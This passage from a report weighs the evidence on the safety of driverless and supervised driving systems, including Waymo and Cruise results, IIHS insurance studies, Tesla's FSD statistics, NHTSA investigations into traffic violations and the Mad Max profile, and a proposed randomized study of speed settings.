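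### Other driverless fleets

Waymo's results may not hold for other companies. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also published figures in 2023 showing that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers. That October, one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in 2024. Cruise's figures may have been accurate, but they covered a million miles, which was too few to show how the car would behave after such a rare event.

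Newer fleets face the same difficulty. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a company whose cars crashed at that rate would expect only about three in 14 million miles. A record without serious crashes over fewer miles is weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers.

In September 2026, a member of the public asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in school zones while children are arriving or leaving. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, the agency has not yet opened a formal investigation and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to do so.

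Speed near schools matters even for a car that reacts well. In early 2026, a Waymo car struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica after braking from about 17 to 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h), and the child reported minor injuries. If the car had been going 10 mph faster when it began to brake, it would have hit the child much harder. In driverless operation the company chooses the speed, since there is no driver to brake or pick a calmer profile.

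### Insurance studies of supervised driving

In 2024, IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), published studies of BMW and Nissan cars with supervised driving systems. Using insurance claims and police-reported crashes, they found little evidence that these systems prevent more crashes than other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, already do. David Harkey, president of both organizations, compared supervised driving to heated seats and electric windows, which make a car more pleasant but not safer.

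These studies come from organizations with no system to sell, and they compare cars from the same makers. Their weakness is that insurers usually know whether a car has a system but not whether it was on when the car crashed. Suppose drivers use the system for 10 per cent of their miles, and it halves the crash rate while it is on. If those miles are as risky as the rest, the car's total crashes fall by only 5 per cent, which is hard to detect. The fall would be smaller still if drivers used the system on motorways, where each mile carries less risk. The results therefore make a large overall benefit unlikely, but the studies could have missed a moderate benefit or harm during use.

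The cars in these studies were also several years old, and their systems did little more than keep the lane and follow the car ahead. Tesla's FSD handles junctions and city traffic as well. It may prevent crashes that the older systems could not, but it can also make new mistakes, such as turning into the wrong lane.

### Tesla's own figures

Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and other Tesla leaders have cited statistics as proof that FSD is up to 10 times safer than human drivers. Tesla also showed its statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands while seeking approval there. According to newmobility.news (2026), Tesla's representative told European officials that a car using FSD could travel more than seven times as far before a crash.

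Reuters asked eleven independent traffic-safety researchers to examine the method behind Tesla's figures, and ten of them called the result misleading marketing rather than a safety analysis. longform.social's summary of the criticism describes two errors. Tesla compared its rate of crashes in which airbags went off with a general US crash rate that included much milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American car, which is considerably older and has fewer safety features.

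In the earlier arithmetic, a mismatch in severity and a favourable mix of roads made an average fleet look five times as safe as it was, and newer cars would add to that. Faulty comparisons alone could produce a ratio of seven, so that ratio can't serve as an estimate of FSD's benefit. FSD may still have a benefit, and Tesla's figure may not have come from exactly these errors.

Tesla's data for the European approval account for the road mix by separating types of road, but drivers still choose when to switch FSD on, and may drive by hand in heavy rain or at a confusing junction. They also take over when FSD makes a mistake, and if they brake in time, no crash is recorded. The data are a fair measure of supervised driving as people use it, but they can't show how safe the software would be on its own.

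RDW's 24 million Dutch kilometres without a relevant incident are also weak evidence. A common rule of thumb is that if an event has not happened over a given distance, its highest plausible rate is three events per that distance, or one per 8 million kilometres here. Dutch roads have very roughly one death per 200 million kilometres driven, so 24 million kilometres would probably pass without a death, with or without FSD.

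Others have had trouble checking Tesla's claims. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that the affair had exposed dangerous gaps in the agency's data collection on automated cars. Reuters later found that European regulators were keeping FSD safety data secret. In June, ETSC asked transport ministers not to recognise the Dutch approval until Tesla or the authorities had published meaningful evidence from real roads.

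### Fatal crashes and who was driving

Individual crashes can show how supervised driving fails, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports on federal filings that list one of Tesla's two systems as engaged. The public versions are redacted, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what went wrong.

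It can be hard to classify a crash as manual, supervised or driverless. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 that was reportedly driving itself crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, later found that the driver had overridden the system. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, he had "fully pressed down on the accelerator".

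Federal rules require makers to report a crash if a supervised system was on in the 30 seconds before it. Tesla uses five seconds in its own statistics. Under either rule, a crash can count against FSD even if the driver caused it by pressing the wrong pedal. Counting only crashes with the system on at impact would be worse, because it would omit crashes in which the driver took over too late to prevent them. Investigators have to examine the sequence of events in each case, as the NTSB did in Texas.

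That takes time and access to the car's data. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past the cones and flares of a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the 22-year-old driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on. If his account is right, both the driver monitoring and the software's detection of the closure failed, and sleeping would have been unsafe whatever driving style he had chosen.

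### The investigation of traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and fires that injured 23 people. Most reports involved cars that ran red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic.

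In six crashes, a Tesla with FSD on entered a junction against a red light and then collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped before entering. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. The reports are not a random sample of FSD trips, so they can't show how often FSD runs red lights or whether human drivers do so less often.

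NHTSA is mainly examining whether FSD acts too unexpectedly for the driver to supervise it. This matters for style settings because the driver has less time to react at higher speeds. At 50 km/h, a car 30 metres from a red light reaches the junction in 2.2 seconds. At 78 km/h, Lambert's speed when he got his ticket, it takes 1.4 seconds. The driver has to notice that the car isn't slowing and press the brake well before that.

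In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions. The agency had by then received 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Tesla's answers were due by 19 January 2026, but it got an extension. According to a NHTSA memo from January 2026, Tesla said its search for possible violations had left 8,313 records for staff to read, at about 300 a day. After that, it expected to process only 10 confirmed incidents a week. Electrek (2026) reported a second extension in February.

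NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 20 March, gave Tesla until 17 April to finish answering questions about crashes. No finding, recall or move to the next stage of investigation appears to have followed, so the case is best treated as an open preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA decides whether a possible defect deserves closer study.

A separate investigation into how FSD handles glare, fog and dust is further along. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which now covers about 3.2 million cars. The NHTSA summary lists nine crashes, one fatal. The agency is examining whether the software detects when its cameras' view is poor and warns the driver in time. A car that fails to detect this will keep up the speed its profile allows, so a faster profile could make the fault more dangerous, though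 the summary doesn't include which profiles the drivers had chosen.

### The questions about Mad Max

Tesla released its fastest speed profile, Mad Max, about a week after the traffic-violation investigation began. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) claims that the profile exceeds speed limits by 30 mph (48 km/h). The article's headline overstates what the agency did. NHTSA was asking Tesla for more information about the profile, according to *Feds probe Tesla about its "Mad Max" mode*, which cites Reuters.

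NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025) asks for 33 facts about each incident, including the software version, the car's speed at the first alert and the time between the alert and the violation. It doesn't ask which profile was selected or mention Mad Max, and its definition of the alleged defect covers traffic lights, signs, lanes and railway crossings but not speeding.

NHTSA could still learn something about profiles, because it asked Tesla for the cars' data logs, which may record the profile in use. When it opened the case, it also said it might add other types of violation. But its inquiries don't seem to have led to any published finding about Mad Max, and the lack of one is not evidence that the profile is safe.

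The request covers how many miles Tesla's cars drove with FSD on and off. To calculate crash rates by profile, NHTSA would also need the miles driven in each profile, broken down by type of road. Without those figures, ten crashes in Hurry and five in Chill could mean that Hurry is more dangerous, or only that people drive twice as many miles in it.

### How to measure the effect of the setting

Waymo's figures and the insurance studies compare cars without varying the driving style. Tesla's data for the European approval aren't broken down by profile or offset. The closest evidence is still indirect and comes from the physics of stopping, studies of speed in manual driving, and simulations such as StyleDrive.

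Even crash rates for each profile would not show which profile is safer. People may select Hurry when they are late, Chill when it rains and Mad Max because they enjoy fast driving. Hurry might then have fewer crashes per mile than Chill simply because people use it on clear days and empty motorways.

Random assignment would solve most of this problem. A carmaker could run such a study through its ordinary software updates:

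1. Owners who agree to take part are divided at random into two groups. The cars in one group start every trip in a calm profile with a maximum speed at the legal limit, and those in the other start in the standard profile with a margin of 10 per cent.
2. Drivers can change the setting during a trip, but the car returns to its assigned default at the next start.
3. The car records the type of road, the speed limit, the weather and the setting for every mile, along with its actual speed and following gap. It does this when the driver is in control as well.
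4. Researchers outside the company count crashes in both groups by the same definition, along with harsh braking, time over the speed limit, takeovers and glances away from the road.
5. They compare the two groups as they were assigned, for each type of road and in total, including the drivers who changed their setting.

The last step is needed because some drivers in the calm group will choose a faster profile, and they probably differ from those who don't. Moving them to the other group would bring back the original problem. Researchers can adjust for these choices afterwards. Suppose the second group drives 70 per cent of its miles in the standard profile, the calm group drives 30 per cent, and the second group has 4 per cent more crashes. The difference of 40 percentage points in use produced the extra 4 per cent, so a complete switch from calm to standard would add about 10 per cent,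 if the effect is the same for everyone.

The study also has to count miles driven by hand, because a driver who dislikes her assigned style might switch the system off and drive herself. Counting only supervised miles would leave out any crashes she then had, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

Serious crashes are rare, so the study would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs to drive about

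$$E = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(r_1+r_2)}{(r_2-r_1)^2}$$

million miles, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two groups' crash rates per million miles. If the calm group has 1 crash per million miles and the other has 1.2, each group must drive 7.84 × 2.2 / 0.04, or 431 million miles. At 6,000 miles per car in a year, that takes about 72,000 cars in each group. A smaller difference of 12 per cent, which is what the earlier exponent for urban injury crashes predicts from a 10 per cent rise in mean speed, would take about 192,000. Only a large carmaker could do this, but Tesla has nearly 3 million cars with FSD in the United States.

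Harsh braking and speeding are much more common than crashes. If a car brakes harshly once every 100 miles, the same formula gives only about 43,000 miles per group to detect a difference of 20 per cent. A few hundred cars could drive that in a month, though the study would need more cars because some drivers brake harshly far more often than others. Such a study could give an early warning, but it couldn't replace the larger study of crashes. A car that follows closely may brake harshly more often without crashing more, and a driver who has stopped watching may not brake at all.

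Tesla cut the European speed margin from 50 to 10 per cent in November 2026, which allows an easier but weaker test. RDW receives monthly reports from Tesla and could compare speeds and crashes before and after the change. But the days were getting shorter at the same time, and Tesla made other changes in the same update, so RDW would also need to compare the trend with that for manually driven Teslas.

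### The evidence for each arrangement

| Arrangement | Best evidence | Main weakness | What one may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | Police records and mileage for whole cities, as used by Waymo | Many crashes go unreported, and sober, attentive drivers can't be separated from the rest | Crash rates differ several-fold between places, so a national average is a poor standard |
| Supervised driving, fixed style | Insurance and crash studies by IIHS and HLDI | They don't record when the system was on, and the cars are older | A large overall reduction in crashes is unlikely for these systems, while a moderate benefit or harm is possible |
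| Supervised driving, style setting | Physics, studies of human speed, and simulation | No random comparison of profiles or offsets on real roads | Faster and closer settings probably raise risk, by an unknown amount |
| Driverless operation | Waymo's 271 million miles and its peer-reviewed study | Company analysis, five US areas, no motorways | Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets, which need not hold for other companies |
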